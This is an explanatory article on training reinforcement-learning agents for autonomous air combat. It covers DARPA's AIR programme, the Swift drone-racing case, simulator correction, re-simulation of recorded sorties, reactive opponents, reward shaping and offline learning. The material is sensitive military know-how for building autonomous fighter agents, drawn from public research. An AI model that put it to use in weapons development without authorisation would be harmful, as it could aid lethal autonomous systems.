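DARPA has made this problem one of two technical areas in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which follows an earlier one on dogfighting and deals with several aircraft fighting beyond visual range. DARPA's *AIR* page describes this area as creating "fast and accurate models that capture uncertainty and automatically improve with more data". The models are meant to capture uncertainty about both the adversary and the agent's own side, including deception. The other area covers the agents.

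DARPA invited proposals in November 2022. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reported a first phase of 18 months with $30 million in awards and a second of 30 months with $40 million. Jim Morris reported for Warrior Maven that Lockheed Martin received $4.6 million to build surrogate models of aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare and weapons over 18 months. A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow, detailed simulation. Reinforcement learning needs so many simulated fights that a very accurate radar model would be useless for training if each second of combat took a minute to compute. Surrogates add another source of error, however, because a surrogate can differ from the detailed simulation, which can itself differ from the real radar.

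The programme is now moving to real aircraft. In July 2026 DARPA said that AIR would use the converted F-16s to test several agents in flight and would continue improving the "speed and predictivity of model development". According to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*, the tests should grow from single aircraft to several over the following 12 to 24 months. The public documents describe only aims. DARPA appears not to have published how accurate the models are, how they express uncertainty or how much they improved after a flight. It may never publish this information, because it asked for teams cleared for highly classified work.

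### Swift, a complete cycle in drone racing

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, is the best documented case of the whole loop. In June 2022 it raced three human champions in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport (according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*), on a course with seven gates and a 75-metre lap. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes each step of the loop.

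They first trained a policy in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The drone then flew this policy around the real course while a motion-capture system of external cameras measured its true position and supplied it to the policy. The drone also recorded what its own camera and motion sensors would have reported. Three runs, about 50 seconds of flight in total, provided the data for the residual models.

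The researchers fitted one correction for sensing and another for motion. At high speed the camera image blurs, and the drone's estimate of where it is drifts. Nine Gaussian processes modelled this drift, one for each component of position, velocity and attitude. Because the drift varied between runs, the simulator drew a new plausible version of it for each training run. The error in the drone's motion was much more repeatable, so a simpler method was enough. For each simulated moment, the program found the five most similar moments among 800 to 1,000 recorded samples and used them to estimate the acceleration missing from the simulator.

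The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. Swift used only its onboard sensors in the races. It won five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time.

Kaufmann and colleagues used the 50 seconds of flight to correct a simulator that was already good. They had previously used system identification on other real data, fitting the coefficients of the aerodynamic model to motion-capture recordings from the race track and the settings of the motor controller to its detailed logs. After this fitting, the simulator predicted motor commands to within 1 per cent.

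Tests in simulation suggest that the corrections mattered. Three other approaches, including a policy trained with domain randomisation, failed to finish a single lap once the simulated sensing or aerodynamics became realistic. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favoured Swift because it had real data. When they gave the other three the same model of sensor noise, all of them improved, but only Swift's method completed the course reliably.

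Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the process once. They recorded new flights, fitted new residuals and retrained, but the lap times of the two versions differed by only 0.02 seconds in simulation. The first round had captured nearly everything there was to correct on a fixed course in a closed hangar.

Swift's ten losses show what the corrections left out. Four came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. The policy received no information about the other drone, so it could not have learned to avoid collisions with it even from a perfect model of Swift's own flight. In a *Nature* commentary that appears in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon wrote that the system would still have to handle wind, changing light and less distinct gates.

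### Faster corrections and harder machines

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They replayed recorded movements in the simulator and used reinforcement learning to learn a correction to each command that would make the simulated robot end up where the real one had. For instance, if the simulated leg motors were too strong, the correction would weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot failed to jump, as the real one had. The team then retrained the original policy in the simulator with the correction, and removed the correction before returning the policy to the real robot.

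Collecting the data was the hard part. A correction for all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips, and the violent movements overheated the motors and broke two robots. The team therefore corrected only the ankles, using 100 clips. The average position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres in a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres in a movement not used to train the correction.

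Gao and colleagues also compared the main methods, using a second simulator in place of the real world. After one second of replay, the average position error was 80.8 millimetres with no correction, 77.6 after system identification, 68.1 with a residual added to the simulator's output and 37.9 with their correction to the commands. Over a quarter of a second, the output residual was worse than no correction, and the researchers concluded that it had overfitted to peculiarities of its training data. The comparison is weak evidence against system identification in general, because the team adjusted only the mass, its distribution and the motor settings. On the real robot, they compared their method only with the uncorrected policy.

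Two drone studies from the Zurich laboratory behind Swift shortened the loop of correcting the simulator and updating the policy to seconds. Both use differentiable simulation, in which the program calculates how a small change in the policy would change the reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning estimates this from many trials. In Pan and colleagues' system, the drone keeps flying while a computer on the ground refits the residual every three seconds and updates the policy every five. In simulation, under a strong disturbance, the hovering error was 0.105 metres, compared with 0.231 for a learned controller trained with domain randomisation and 0.552 for a more conventional adaptive controller. In real flight, the team made a 190-gram drone about 37 per cent heavier and blew a fan at it, and it adapted within two or three updates.

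Ren and colleagues let the drone speed up as its model improved. Its top speed rose from 2.0 metres per second under a cautious initial policy to 7.3 after about 100 seconds of real flight. When the team clipped the propellers or added a 60-gram weight, a single update of the residual removed most of the error this caused. The team started each simulated run at the drone's latest real position and kept it short to limit the growth of errors from the imperfect model.

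A team can also skip most of this work. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) transferred policies directly from simulation to real drones without extensive system identification, using domain randomisation and a policy that adapts as it flies.

### How a fighter differs

The test pilot Gregory Search warns in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that conclusions about fighters drawn from drone simulations would probably be invalid, because the two aircraft differ in speed and manoeuvrability. The fitting formulas apply to any vehicle, but the amount of data needed does not carry over from drones to fighters. Swift repeatedly flew the same lap, so 50 seconds of data covered most of what it would do in a race. A dogfight can reach almost any part of the flight envelope, depending partly on what the opponent does. The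 data must also cover changes in air density, which at 22,000 feet is about half its sea-level value, and in the jet's weight as it burns fuel. Michael Planer, who leads BAE Systems' work on the AIR program, said that reliable air combat performance takes "a vast amount of data" (*Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement (AIR) program to advance autonomous air combat*, 2024).

A jet engine also responds more slowly than a drone's motors. It can take seconds to go from idle to full thrust, while the motors on the drones that Pan and colleagues flew have time constants of about 0.03 seconds. The F-16 model that Search uses has 13 equations, one of them for this lag. An error in the modeled lag would be easy to mistake for an error in drag, because both change how fast the jet regains speed after a turn.

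The F-16 poses a more awkward problem because its designers made it unstable to improve its manoeuvrability. After a disturbance, the airframe does not return to steady flight on its own, so a flight-control computer has to keep correcting it. If engineers replayed only the recorded movements of the control surfaces, a tiny error in the starting conditions could grow until the simulated jet tumbled. They therefore need to simulate the computer too, but its corrections can hide errors in the simulated aerodynamics. The pilot or agent in effect requests a manoeuvre, and if the real wing produces less lift than the simulated one, the computer can raise the nose further until the jet reaches the requested load. The real and simulated turn rates then match, but the real jet flies at a higher angle of attack and loses more speed. Engineers would miss this error if they fitted a residual model to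 turn rate alone.

The X-62A's logs partly reflect how well it imitates its simulated F-16, so a correction learned from them may not suit an ordinary fighter. The converted F-16s should provide more representative data because, according to DARPA, the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged.

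## Changing the recorded engagement

Once the corrected simulator reproduces a flight, engineers can change it. One recorded dogfight can become thousands, with stronger wind, a faster missile or an opponent who turns the other way. The conditions are fairly easy to change, but the fight itself is harder because the log holds only one pilot's responses to one set of moves.

### What can change, and by how much

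| What changes | Example | What sets the range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions and speeds | Opponent starts two miles further back | Error in the reconstructed track, or what the aircraft could have reached |
| Wind | 20 knots stronger | Weather records for that height and season |
| Control delay | 0.15 to 0.25 seconds instead of 0.2 | Spread of the delays measured in several playbacks |
| Sensor noise and dropouts | Track lost for three seconds | Errors and gaps in recorded tracks |
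| Missile properties | Longer motor burn | Test data or intelligence estimates |
| Opponent's choices | Breaks right instead of left | What the pilot could see and the aircraft could do |

Small variations account for what the engineers don't know about the recorded flight. If a one-degree sensor error leaves the opponent's position uncertain by 175 metres, the simulator can start the opponent anywhere within a few hundred metres of the reconstructed point. Larger variations represent fights that could have happened instead, so physics and tactics set their limits.

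The values also have to fit together. If engineers sample each one separately, some variants will include an opponent with full tanks forty minutes after take-off. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, faced a similar problem when creating new paths for a car in recorded traffic. They generated candidates with a planning model and removed those that left the road, broke the laws of motion or stayed too close to the original path. They checked the rest by hand and kept only those that led to conflicts the other drivers could reasonably have avoided.

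Air combat researchers have published ranges of starting conditions for general training. In *BVR Gym*, a simulator from Saab and Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology, Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to evade missiles launched from 40 to 80 kilometres away. The agent started on any heading, at 300 to 365 metres per second and between 6,000 and 10,000 metres. Real missile performance is classified, so they based the missile on estimates from open sources. Such estimates can affect when an agent learns to turn. When Sun and Tan changed only the guidance method of a simulated missile, it reached the same target in 28 seconds instead of 36. That was a single test case, but an agent that had timed its last turn for the slower missile would have turned eight seconds too late.

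The number of combinations grows quickly. Five values for each of eight properties give 390,625 variants. Sun and Tan's faster simulator runs a one-against-one fight at about 104 times real speed, so a single copy would need 26 days to run every variant of a ten-minute engagement. Engineers can run many copies at once, but they usually also sample combinations at random instead of trying them all.

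### Branching from a moment in the log

The changed run can begin partway through the log. If the agent lost in the fifth minute, engineers can load the state from just before the decisive turn and let the fight continue from there in many different ways. That state must include positions and speeds, any missiles in flight, commands that have not yet taken effect, and the agent's memory, if its policy keeps one. Engineers can rebuild that memory by feeding the agent its recorded inputs up to the branching point.

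If the branch starts too late, the agent may already have lost. If it starts too early, the run includes many decisions that had nothing to do with the loss. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, chose the point for simulated cars by using a value estimate, which is the future reward that the training software expects from a given moment. They set a threshold

*V*ₜₕᵣ = *V*ₘₐₓ − ρ(*V*ₘₐₓ − *V*_f)

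where *V*ₘₐₓ is the highest estimate in the seconds before the failure, *V*_f is the estimate at the failure, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The program restarts from the latest saved moment at which the estimate still reached the threshold. They used a ρ of 0.5, so if the estimate in a dogfight fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the program would go back to the last moment at which it was at least 0.45.

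From that moment, the same policy tried again with driving styles from cautious to aggressive. After training on the successful retries, it scored 66.6 out of 100 on a benchmark of difficult traffic, up from 58.5. The score was 65.2 when every retry began three seconds before the failure and 62.8 when it began one second before. When every retry used the original style, the score was only 59.8, so most of the gain depended on varying the driving style.

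Two branches can also differ by luck alone. Wei and colleagues therefore used the same random draws in every branch from a given moment, then reran the best branch with new draws. About 12 per cent of the selected recoveries failed this check.

### Searching for the variants in which the agent fails

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If an agent loses in one variant out of a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 random runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one loss. A directed search measures how close each run came to failure, for example by how far the missile missed. It then makes small changes to the closest runs and keeps those that bring the missile closer. The search can get stuck around one weakness and never find others, so engineers need to start it from many different variants.

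A loss found this way may not be the agent's fault, because a search that can move the missile's launch point will eventually put it too close for any aircraft to escape. One check is to have other policies fly the same variant. If any of them survives, the loss was avoidable. Wei and colleagues' retries served a similar purpose, and 41 per cent of their searches found an acceptable way to complete the failed task. The tasks in the other 59 per cent may still have been possible, since the researchers tried only five driving styles.

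The search also can't show how often the agent would lose in practice, because it is designed to find losses. To estimate that rate, engineers need a separate random sample in which each condition appears about as often as they expect the agent to encounter it.

### Domain randomisation and its price

Even after correction, engineers don't know the simulator's properties exactly. Domain randomisation turns that uncertainty into part of the training. Before each simulated fight, the program draws a new set of properties θ, such as drag, delay and sensor noise, from a chosen range. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest average reward *R* over the whole range:

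π* = arg max E[*R*(π, θ)], with θ drawn from *p*(θ)

Here E means the average and *p*(θ) describes how often the program draws each set of values. Have Remy used randomised training. James Wang, who worked on it as a flight test engineer, told Aerospace America that the hope was for real-world dynamics to be "some intersection of all the domain randomizations you've done in training".

An invented example shows what happens when the range is wrong. An agent dives after an opponent at 150 metres per second and must pull out above a minimum height. It loses 15 metres of height for every 0.1 seconds of control delay. If training covered delays of up to 0.1 seconds and the real delay is 0.2, an agent that left no other margin will end up 15 metres too low. If training covered delays of up to two seconds, the agent may learn to pull out 300 metres early, although 30 would have been enough. It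 would then break off attacks it could have finished. Long delays can have this effect even if they are rare in training, because a crash loses the agent so much more reward than a missed shot.

An agent with memory can partly avoid this drawback by comparing its recent commands with the aircraft's response, estimating the delay and pulling out accordingly.

Published results, including the drone studies, show that randomisation can help or fall short, but they don't measure how the width of the range affects performance. Sun and Tan trained an air combat policy on five types of aircraft instead of only the F-16, and its average win rate across the five rose from 47 to 55 per cent. Its win rate rose even in the F-16, from 53 to 66 per cent, but fell in the F-22, from 80 to 77. These figures come from older simulation runs for which only totals survive, so small differences may mean little.

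### Why a recorded opponent becomes invalid

In the simplest re-simulation, the opponent repeats its recorded path. If the agent starts its 6 g turn two seconds earlier than it did in the recording, then by the time the recorded turn would have begun, its jet points 27 degrees away from the recorded heading and is more than 100 metres from the recorded position. A human opponent would see this and respond, but the simulated opponent keeps repeating the manoeuvres it flew against the agent's original path.

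The agent can then get behind an opponent that never defends itself, and the simulator will count this as a win. If the agent trains on many such fights, it will learn manoeuvres that work only against an opponent that doesn't react. A recorded missile path doesn't respond to the agent either, but engineers can fix this more easily by letting the simulated missile steer towards the agent's new position.

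How long the opponent's recorded path stays valid depends on what the opponent could have noticed. In a close dogfight, it may stay valid for only a second or two. Beyond visual range, it could stay valid longer, because a pilot who is not tracking the agent's aircraft would not react to its turn.

Fixed replay is still useful in training. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a driving system whose reward compares each step with the path a human driver took. The paper argues that this comparison makes sense only if the surrounding traffic also stays as recorded, because the human was responding to that traffic. Fixed replay could similarly help an agent learn to copy a good pilot, but the agent would have to stay close to the pilot's path.

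### What driving studies found

*AETHER*, a driving study, compared fixed and reactive traffic by running four driving systems through the same recorded scenes with each. The reactive cars kept to their recorded paths and speeds until something blocked them, and then they braked. Over 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with fixed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, in which a replayed car drove into a tested car that had left its recorded path. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be chance.

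The four systems ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, but the gaps between adjacent systems were too small to be sure of that order. Fixed replay was therefore a poor guide to why the systems crashed, but it may still have been good enough for comparing them. The researchers did not test whether their reactive cars behaved like real drivers.

Zhang and colleagues chose 2,636 more extreme scenarios, in which the tested car's new path would disturb the traffic. Fixed replay produced a collision with the tested car in 83 per cent of them.

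In air combat, testing against fixed replays would probably make the agent look better than it is, because the recorded opponent can't respond to the agent's moves as a pilot trying to win would. The driving systems looked worse than they were because the other drivers couldn't react to avoid a collision.

### Scripted, imitated and self-trained opponents

The simplest reactive opponent follows written rules. Scukins and colleagues' opponent evades an incoming missile before it attacks. Sun and Tan provide six scripted opponents, including an aggressive one, one that keeps its distance and one that flies straight ahead. Scripts need few resources, and an engineer can read them to see why the opponent turned. But an agent can learn a script's patterns. In Scukins and colleagues' one-against-one fights, the agent at first lost every time and later won more often than it lost. It always faced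 the same rules from the same starting position, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do against another opponent.

Scripts can also distort a comparison between agents. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced scripted traffic in a driving benchmark with traffic that had learned from recorded human driving. This reversed the order of two planners on the hard scenarios. The score of a leading rule-based planner fell from 75 to 67, while that of a planner that had learned from data rose from 69 to 76. A replay of the human driver's path scored 69 in scripted traffic and 86 in learned traffic. This suggests that the scripted cars did not respond as real ones would, but the test favoured the learned traffic because only the cars most involved with the tested car used the learned model, and the rest repeated the log.

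Opponents trained to imitate the people in recorded logs should make more realistic choices, at least in situations the logs contain. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the best imitation model cut the average number of cars that wrongly hit the tested car from 0.98 under fixed replay to 0.14. When the same model controlled every vehicle, including the tested car, the average was 0.01. Part of that gap arises because a model that controls all the cars can coordinate them. The researchers also attribute it to the training data, which contain few examples of how people respond to a car that behaves unexpectedly.

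An air force also has to decide whose flights to imitate. It can record its own pilots in training, including those who play the enemy, but it will have few logs of real enemy pilots. The team that reconstructed the battle of 73 Easting faced a similar shortage of records from the Iraqi side.

In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, or an earlier version of it, and improves as the agent improves. This needs no human data, and the opponent can discover tactics that no script contains. But the agent may learn to beat only opponents like itself. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested a self-play driving policy on 1,000 crowded scenes. It scored 59 out of 100 when policies of its own kind drove the other cars, 47 in imitated traffic, 45 in scripted traffic and 37 against fixed replay. The fixed replay may explain part of the drop to 37, but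 not the drops to 47 and 45. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that its policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, which is a likely reason for such drops.

A little human data can reduce the problem. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) penalised a self-play policy for straying too far from a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving. Among replayed human drivers, the policy caused collisions in 0.7 per cent of cases, compared with 2.1 per cent for pure self-play and 1.6 per cent for an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving.

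Self-play may suit air combat better than driving. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that drivers have to share conventions, whereas self-play can produce strong play against any opponent in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. A dogfight is close to such a game, though both sides can lose. However, strong play is not necessarily realistic, and an agent that has met only perfect opponents may miss chances to exploit a human pilot's mistakes.

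No single remedy has proved best across the driving studies. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training one car in a mixture of replayed and scripted traffic. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), training with half the vehicles reactive and half replayed gave the most robust results. A fight between two aircraft has only one opponent, so engineers can't mix types within a fight, but they can change the opponent's type from one fight to the next and keep one type out of training for a later test.

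An opponent can also learn from the pilots it meets. In 2021 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, described an AI opponent that pilots fought in simulators. One pilot, Fang Guoyu, narrowly beat the AI with a carefully planned tactic, and in the next session the AI used the same tactic to beat him. The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights* took the story from an English account in *Global Times*, another state outlet, and warned readers about the source. The report includes no technical description of how the AI learned and no evidence that it used logs from real flights.

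### Changing one action and keeping the rest

Engineers may also want to know whether the agent would have won a particular fight if it had turned earlier. Re-simulation with freshly drawn conditions only shows how often an early turn works in general. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for answering such questions, which are called counterfactual because they concern something that did not happen. The method treats an outcome as the result of fixed rules applied to the agent's actions and to unseen conditions that the agent could not influence. Engineers first infer those conditions from the record, then run the simulator again with the same conditions, changing only the action.

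Suppose an agent breaks off a fight and flees towards safety, 60 seconds away. The opponent starts 4 kilometres short of gun range and catches it. Before the fight, it seemed equally likely that the opponent could fly 40, 80 or 120 metres per second faster than the agent, which would let it gain 2.4, 4.8 or 7.2 kilometres in 60 seconds. Would the agent have escaped if it had fled earlier, with the opponent 6 kilometres short of gun range and the same 60 seconds to fly?

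If the simulation draws new conditions, only the fastest opponent catches the aircraft, so the risk is one in three. But the real opponent closed a gap of 4 kilometres, which rules out the slowest speed. One of the two remaining speeds would have closed 6 kilometres, so the risk in this particular fight is one in two. If the chase also lasted 50 seconds, according to the log, the opponent was gaining 80 metres per second, and the earlier escape would have worked.

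If the simulator were perfect, averaging such answers over many flights would give the same result as ordinary simulation. The method helps when the simulator's rules are accurate but its builders don't know which conditions are common. Buesing and colleagues tested it on a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets while most of the board is hidden at any moment. A model that invented starting boards often produced puzzles with no solution, so its estimates of how well a policy would play were inaccurate. Boards inferred from complete recorded games gave accurate estimates, and a policy trained on inferred boards did better than one trained on invented ones.

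The researchers gave their program the true rules of the puzzle, and they used examples with the hidden squares visible to train the part that infers the board. Engineers working from a flight log have neither advantage. If they infer the conditions wrongly, they may blame the agent's turn for a loss that something else caused and overestimate the alternative.

Engineers also have to decide what the agent's action could not have changed. Fleeing could not have changed the opponent's fuel and engine power at that moment, but it could have changed the path the opponent then took. The example assumes that the opponent would have chased just as hard from 6 kilometres, when it might have turned back or fired a missile. Engineers therefore need a model of how the opponent reacts, but the log shows only one choice that the opponent made in that position.

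## Training on the variations

Each variation of a recorded fight can serve as a training episode, a single run from start to finish. Air forces and manufacturers appear not to have published how they train on recorded fights, but the methods are public, and several teams have tried them on simulated fighters.

### The training loop

A loop that mixes recorded fights with ordinary ones could look like this:

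```
start with the policy that flew the last sortie
repeat until the test score stops rising:
    for a chosen share of episodes:
        pick a recorded sortie and a moment in it
        pick a variation of that moment
    for the rest:
        pick an ordinary training scenario
    pick an opponent
    run the episode and store each situation, action and reward
    add up the rewards that followed each action
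    update the policy
    every 1,000 episodes:
        test the policy on a fixed set of fights
        save it if it is the best so far
```

The program runs many episodes at once. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that Lockheed Martin built for a contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16s. The agent finished second and beat a human F-16 instructor pilot 5–0. It had three manoeuvring policies and a top-level policy that chose between them ten times a second. Each manoeuvring policy took up to a month to train on a machine that ran 21 copies of the simulator.

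Engineers on the company's later missile-evasion project, Have Remy, updated its agents within hours, so they probably adjusted existing agents or used much faster simulations. Aerospace America reports that the project began with dozens of agents in simplified simulations. The best moved up to more detailed simulations, and at least five flew on the X-62A.

### One policy update

The policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, written here as *w*. It gives each action *a* a probability π(*a* | *s*; *w*) in each situation *s*. After an episode, the simplest policy-gradient method changes the numbers as follows:

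*w* ← *w* + α Σₜ (*G*ₜ − *b*ₜ) ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ; *w*)

*G*ₜ is the return, the sum of the rewards that followed the action at moment *t*, and *b*ₜ is the return that the training software predicted from that situation. The term with ∇ gives the direction to change *w* to make the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes an action more likely if the fight went better than predicted after it, and less likely if the fight went worse.

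In a simple example, a policy has one adjustable number, *w*, and decides only whether to break left or right. The probability of breaking left is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), so at *w* = 0 it is 50 per cent, and the ∇ term for a left break is 0.5. The agent breaks left and survives, earning a return of 1 when the software had predicted 0.2. With α at 0.5, *w* rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of breaking left rises to 55 per cent. If a missile had hit the agent, the return would have been −1 and the probability would have fallen to 43 per cent. A lucky escape has the same effect as a skilful one, so the program needs many episodes to average out luck.

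Proximal policy optimisation limits how far one update can move the policy, which makes training more stable (Pierron and Lahire, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, 2026).

The formula assumes that the current policy chose the actions. In a flight log, an older version of the agent or a human pilot chose them, so engineers can't apply the formula directly to the log. Pope and colleagues used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen by older policies. It trains a second network to estimate the return of each action and makes actions with high estimates more likely. It also rewards the policy for keeping its choices somewhat random.

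### How the reward shapes behaviour

In the AlphaDogfight contest, an agent scored only while its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose. An untrained agent would almost never get there, so it would have nothing to learn from. Later rewards also count for less in training. Pope and colleagues multiplied a reward by 0.99 for every decision that separated it from the action, and their manoeuvring policies made 50 decisions a second. A hit ten seconds away therefore counted for less than 1 per cent of its value. The team added rewards and penalties that the agent would meet sooner:

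| Term | Effect on the reward | Behaviour it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rises when the agent points at the opponent from behind | Turning towards the opponent's tail |
| Own shot | Rises when the opponent is in the agent's gun cone | Taking shots |
| Survival | Falls when the agent is in the opponent's gun cone | Breaking away from an attack |
| Minimum height | Falls near the ground | Pulling out of dives in time |
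| Minimum distance | Falls when the agent follows too closely | Not overshooting |

The height term for an aircraft at *h* feet was

−4 / (1 + e^((*h* − 1300)/20))

The penalty is 0.03 at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,200 feet. An agent that went below 1,000 feet lost the fight, so the penalty trained agents to stay about 300 feet above that limit.

Small changes to the reward terms produced different styles of fighting. One policy earned twice as much for a shot from 1,000 feet as for one from 2,900, and it fired damaging shots that left it open to a counterattack. Another earned the same reward over most of the gun's range and tended to hold a safe firing position.

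The extra reward terms also seem to have improved results. When the reward for the top-level policy counted only shots taken and suffered, the agent won 91 more of its 300 fights than it lost. Two later versions, which added penalties for pointing away from the opponent and flying low, won 119 and 126 more than they lost. The team had also changed the mix of starting positions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

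The penalty for death can determine whether an agent attacks. Suppose an attack has a 60 per cent chance of a kill, which adds 10 points, and a 40 per cent chance of death, which subtracts 10. Attacking then earns 2 points on average, so an agent that gets nothing for breaking off will learn to attack. If the penalty for death is 20 points, the same attack loses 2 points on average, and the agent will learn to break off. *Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds separate safety objectives to a dogfighting agent to handle this trade-off.

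In fights between teams, it also matters who receives the reward. When Dantas and colleagues rewarded each aircraft for its own position in informal tests, the agents pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered. Sun and Tan's simulator reports each reward term separately, so engineers can see which one is causing an odd manoeuvre.

### Three ways to use a flight log

Engineers can take starting points from the log of a fight the agent lost without its bad decisions harming the training. But if they use the log as a demonstration, the agent will learn to copy those decisions. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded data without running a simulator, can teach the agent that the decisions turned out badly, but the agent can't try better ones.

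Pope and colleagues started a quarter of the top-level policy's training fights from positions like those in earlier rounds of the contest and another quarter from random positions. The other half began with one aircraft in the other's gun cone, as did every fight for the two shooting policies. The first hit often ended a fight almost at once, so the team also gave both aircraft ten times their normal health to get more practice at shooting and being shot at from each fight.

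Some recorded moments make much better starting points than others. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, trained an agent to cross a simulated maze with a narrow bridge between lava pits. Its episodes began at points taken from about one successful run. After each episode, the program set the weight of that starting point to

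(*H* − *L*) / *H*

where *L* is the number of steps the episode lasted and *H* is the maximum, 500. A point from which the agent lasted 100 steps had a weight of 0.8, while one from which it lasted 450 had a weight of 0.1, so the agent practised most where it soon failed. Over 25 training runs, it matched or beat other methods of combining demonstrations with trial and error, even when those had 15 times as much expert data. When the program chose evenly among the recorded points, training was far slower and did not produce a good policy in the time allowed. In a dogfight, a quick win also ends the episode early, so engineers would have to apply such weights only to fights the agent lost.

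*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robotics paper, also uses varied starting points so a robot can practise stages of a task it would otherwise rarely reach.

The simplest way to imitate a pilot is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the pilot's command from the situation. Dantas and colleagues used 30 simulator recordings of a Brazilian Air Force pilot flying a pop-up attack, in which the jet climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives on a ground target. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A network that received the last five frames scored 0.97 with all 16 inputs and 0.67 with only the seven that instruments measure directly. With the same two sets of inputs, a network that received one frame at a time scored 0.73 and 0.32. Adding synthetic recordings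 made every network that had all 16 inputs worse.

These scores measure how well the networks predicted commands, not whether they could fly the attack. In flight, a cloned agent's small error takes it into a situation slightly different from any in the recordings, where its next error may be larger. In Search's study, a simple controller reliably flew a simulated F-16 through a narrow tunnel, but a network trained to copy it failed. A network trained to copy an autopilot that stayed much closer to the centre succeeded. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning reached the end only some of the time, although a short trial of a few set-ups can't show which method is better in general.

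Another way to imitate a pilot is to reward the agent for staying close to a recorded flight. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) used one trajectory per manoeuvre, which a test pilot had flown in a simulator. At each moment, the agent received a larger reward the closer it was to the recorded roll, flight-path angle, heading and speed. The team also penalised abrupt changes of command, which had made the aircraft oscillate. Agents learned loops, barrel rolls and half-loops in simulations of the F-16 and the Turkish Hurjet trainer, and 27 other pilot trajectories gave similar results. Because the agent practised by trial and error, it could learn to correct its own deviations, which it could not learn from a single recording alone.

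*An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology* reduces the need for real recordings by first training a model on unlimited data from a simulator of a similar aircraft. It then adapts the model to the target aircraft using a small amount of real pilot data.

**Fixed data.** *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the field, calls actions that the data barely covers the central danger of offline reinforcement learning. If a log contains only turns of up to 6 g, the network still estimates the value of a 9 g turn. If that estimate is too high, the policy will choose the turn, and nothing will correct the mistake without a simulator or a flight. *Resilient UAV Trajectory Planning via Few-Shot Meta-Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on drones, warns that an ordinary algorithm generally fails on fixed data for this reason. It uses conservative Q-learning,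 which lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the data. This keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, so it may miss a better manoeuvre that nobody flew.

In Mehra and colleagues' maze, an offline method did well from the usual starting points but much worse from unfamiliar ones. More data would help. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) had records of human games from more than a decade, but the Air Combat Evolution dogfighting programme had only 21 flights. *Mitigating Data Scarcity in Spaceflight Applications for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a similar shortage with artificial trajectories from a generative model, but the policy can then learn that model's errors.

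For a team with a few dozen sorties and a good simulator, the best use of the logs is probably as starting points for simulated flights. The agent can try actions that aren't in the logs, and even a badly flown sortie is useful.

### Why a thousand replays are not a thousand fights

All replays of one sortie share something, such as the weather, the fuel load, the opponent's opening move or an error in the reconstructed track. If the opponent started in a poor position, the agent may win nearly every variation, and the thousandth win adds almost nothing to what the first few hundred showed. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their correction, applied to sorties, is

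effective number = *mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of sorties, *k* is the number of replays of each, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two replays of the same sortie. At *r* = 0, sharing a sortie makes no difference. At *r* = 1, every replay of a sortie has the same result.

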